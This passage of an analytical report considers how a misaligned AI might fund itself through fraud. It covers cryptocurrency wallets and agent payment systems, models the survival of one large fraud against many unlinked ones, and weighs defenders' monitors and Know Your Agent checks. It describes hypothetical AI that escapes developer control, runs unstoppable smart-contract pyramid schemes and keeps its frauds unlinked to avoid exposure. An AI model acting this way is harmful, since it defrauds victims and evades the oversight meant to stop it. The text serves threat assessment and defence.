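Leeson's case also shows that a fraud can cause large losses without giving the fraudster that money. The £800 million was mostly a trading loss, so he could never have spent it. An agent that falsified a company's sales might harm the company badly and gain nothing. To obtain free cash, it would have to move money from the company into an account it controlled.

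### Cryptocurrency and agent payments

Cryptocurrency removes the need for a bank account. A pair of cryptographic keys is enough to create an address that can receive money, and software can generate one without proving who it is. Some AI agents already have wallets. Marino and Juels (2026), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, a position paper first circulated in 2025, warn that this could lead to new kinds of harm. They identify three:

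- **Autonomy:** No bank can freeze an ordinary cryptocurrency address or reverse a payment from it, so it may be impossible to stop a harmful agent from using its money.
- **Anonymity:** Addresses don't carry names, so investigators may be unable to tell which agent made a payment, or whether an AI made it at all.
- **Automaticity:** Smart contracts, which are programs stored on a blockchain, can pay someone automatically once a condition is met. This could help an AI find partners who would not otherwise trust it to pay.

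The main example is an agent that someone has told to increase its cryptocurrency holdings. It launches a pyramid scheme as a smart contract, which nobody can alter or remove. The contract might keep attracting victims even after someone shuts the agent down.

This scenario is hypothetical, but Marino and Juels also describe a real agent that received a wallet containing a novelty token called GOAT. The agent promoted the token, and the market value of its holding rose above $1 million. As with FTX's tokens, selling the whole holding might have brought in much less. The agent did not have to pass an identity check, because people gave it the wallet.

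The bigger difficulty comes when the money enters or leaves the blockchain. Marino and Juels name several places where companies or authorities can still intervene:

- Exchanges and cash machines that convert cryptocurrency into ordinary money can check customers and stop suspicious transactions.
- Companies that hold customers' keys can refuse to move the money.
- Issuers of major stablecoins can freeze particular funds.

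Marino and Juels warn that criminals already get past some of these controls. They also acknowledge, against their own argument, that most blockchains publish every transaction, which can help investigators identify users, and that in rare cases a blockchain's operators have undone transactions. Griffin and Mei relied on such public records to trace scam money.

Victims have to obtain cryptocurrency before they can send it, and an exchange or bank that notices an unusual purchase may be able to warn them, even if it can do nothing about the receiving address. For an AI, cryptocurrency therefore makes money much easier to keep than to collect. An AI holding cryptocurrency would also lack the protection that banks give their customers, so it could not reverse a theft if someone stole its keys. Chen Zhi allegedly lost 127,000 bitcoin in such a theft.

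Payment systems for AI agents may make the money easier to spend. Gong describes x402, a system that lets software pay for an online service with stablecoins without opening an account or signing a contract. This suits small purchases, such as a single data query or one use of an AI model. A seller renting out a large amount of computing power would have more reason to ask who the customer was.

Gong argues that regulated firms need a "Know Your Agent" check, similar to the identity checks on human customers. A firm would have to establish who operates an agent, what it can do, what it is allowed to do, what led to each action and who can stop it. A legal person would remain responsible throughout. Mao and colleagues propose a similar check, in which whoever deploys an agent proves their identity and the company hosting it watches for money laundering. A system that had escaped its developer's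 control would have nobody to vouch for it, so these checks could be a serious obstacle if they became common.

Such agents are still far from common. Gong cites research showing that many entries in one blockchain registry of agents are placeholders with no active agent behind them. The amounts also seem small so far. Mao and colleagues report an unaudited estimate of just over $3 million in payments between agents on one platform, made without any way to hold the money until the buyer had received the service. Marino and Juels report that the market value of tokens related to AI agents at one point exceeded $70 billion. That figure measures something different from payments, and nobody could have spent most of it, as with the claimed value of a fraud.

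### One large fraud or a thousand small ones

An AI that can run many copies need not put all its effort into one scheme. Suppose it can run either one large fraud that brings in $1 billion a year or a thousand small ones that bring in $1 million a year each. Every fraud has a 20 percent chance of exposure each year, and the AI does not replace those it loses. The large fraud survives five years with probability

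0.8^5 = 0.33

If the small frauds are independent, about 200 of them fail in the first year and about 328 are still running after five. The chance that all thousand fail by then is negligible. On average, both plans bring in the same amount of money, because a small fraud is as likely to fail as the large one. But the income from a thousand small frauds is much steadier, which matters to a system that must keep paying for computers.

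The advantage depends on investigators being unable to get from one fraud to the others. Let q be the chance that a small fraud has been exposed by a given date, and let c be the chance that its exposure leads investigators to all the rest. The chance that they have not found the whole group by that date is

(1 − qc)^1000

After one year q is 0.2, and after five years it is 0.67.

| Plan | Still has income after 1 year | Still has income after 5 years |
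|---|---|---|
| One large fraud | 80% | 33% |
| 1,000 frauds with no links | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 1,000 frauds; 1 discovery in 1,000 exposes all | 82% | 51% |
| 1,000 frauds; 1 discovery in 100 exposes all | 14% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 frauds; any discovery exposes all | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |

The group of frauds is more likely than the single fraud to last five years only if fewer than about one in 600 discoveries exposes the rest. If every discovery exposes the rest, the AI is much worse off than with one large fraud, because the first discovery comes after less than two days on average.

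There are good reasons to expect links between the frauds. Mao and colleagues note that agents built on similar models and trained on overlapping data may behave alike. They were concerned about agents all buying or selling at once, but similar behaviour could also help investigators recognise that the same AI was behind many frauds. The accounts that receive the money could connect the frauds too. If a thousand small frauds each needed a different human to hold an account, and each account holder had a 1 percent chance of going to the police in a given year, about ten would do so each year.

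If copies of an AI cooperated, they would create more links between their frauds. In the simulated social network run by Ren and colleagues, fraudsters played by DeepSeek-R1 did much better when they could share information. They also approached many of the same people. Of the ordinary users, 41 percent heard privately from at least two fraudsters, compared with 6 percent when the less successful DeepSeek-V3 played the fraudsters. In a real investigation, someone contacted by two fraudsters could connect accounts that otherwise looked unrelated. An AI might therefore have to give up some of the benefits of cooperation to keep the discovery of one fraud from exposing others.

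An AI could also run short of victims. The 376 Ponzi schemes in Deason's study lasted 4.3 years on average, and the SEC prosecuted them over 25 years, so about 65 of them were running at any one time. A thousand such schemes running at once in the United States would be about 15 times as many. They would compete for the same savers, and regulators would be likely to notice the increase. An AI could use more types of fraud and operate in more countries, but it would then need local accounts in more places.

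### Could AI schemes make Madoff's look trivial?

Soltes thinks AI schemes could be far larger than Bernie Madoff's fraud. His August 2025 interview is titled *AI Schemes Could 'Make Bernie Madoff's Fraud Look Trivial'* (Soltes and Kost, 2025). Fortune similarly predicts that smaller thefts, like the $25 million taken from Arup, will "feel like peanuts" if criminals can use AI for fraud on a large scale.

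The claim is quite plausible if it refers to all fraud that uses AI. BCG cites a Global Anti-Scam Alliance estimate that scams cost consumers and businesses about $442 billion a year. That is more than 25 times the $17.3 billion that Madoff's customers lost over the whole life of his scheme. If successful scams doubled, as BCG forecasts, and the average loss stayed the same, the increase alone would far exceed the losses from Madoff's fraud. But thousands of criminal groups would share this money, and most of them would be people using AI as a tool.

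It is much harder to see how a single AI system could take in ten times Madoff's net loss, or $173 billion. The system would need about 11,800 Ponzi schemes of the median size. If it kept as much from each as the median organiser did, it would have about $27 billion, before paying for accounts and human helpers.

The best argument that an AI could take more than the largest human frauds is that those frauds were limited by what people can do. No fraudster could talk to a million people at once, speak all their languages and remember every conversation. BCG describes a swarm of agents that try different approaches and share the most successful ones, whereas scam compounds have to train new workers. The fraud cases don't show that the largest human fraud is close to the largest possible one.

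Many of these abilities overcome limits on labour, but most of the largest frauds depended more on control of a trusted institution. An AI would have to build such an institution or take over an existing one. An AI that could build a popular exchange could also earn a lot of money honestly from the exchange's fees. Soltes's forecast therefore seems more likely to come true through many separate criminals than through one misaligned system.

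### Defenders' use of AI

Banks, exchanges and social networks can use AI too. BCG, a consultancy, recommends that banks use it to analyse calls to detect new types of scam, automate investigations and test their own defences with simulated attackers. It also suggests that banks create fake customers for scammers to target, in order to learn the scammers' methods, and prepare to hold payments temporarily when fraud suddenly increases. BCG does not estimate how much fraud these measures would prevent.

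In a simulation by Ren and colleagues, an AI monitor that looked only at public posts and comments caught about 75 percent of the accounts run by DeepSeek-V3 without flagging any honest users. Warnings worked less well in DeepSeek-V3's private conversations, where the share that ended in fraud rose from 46 to 50 percent, although such a small difference could be chance.

A real bank would find it harder to avoid false alarms, because fraudsters are much rarer in real life than in the simulation, where they held one in eleven accounts. Suppose a bank has a million accounts, of which 100 belong to fraudsters. A monitor that catches 75 percent of the fraudsters and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of honest customers would flag 75 fraudsters and about 1,000 honest people. The bank would then have to investigate every flagged account or freeze the accounts of many innocent customers.

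BCG expects banks to have one lasting advantage over criminals, earlier use of better models. The best models usually have safeguards against criminal use, and the open models that criminals can modify are typically 6 to 12 months behind. Banks would have this head start over human criminals who rely on open models, but not over an AI fraudster that was itself one of the best models and was acting against its developer's wishes.
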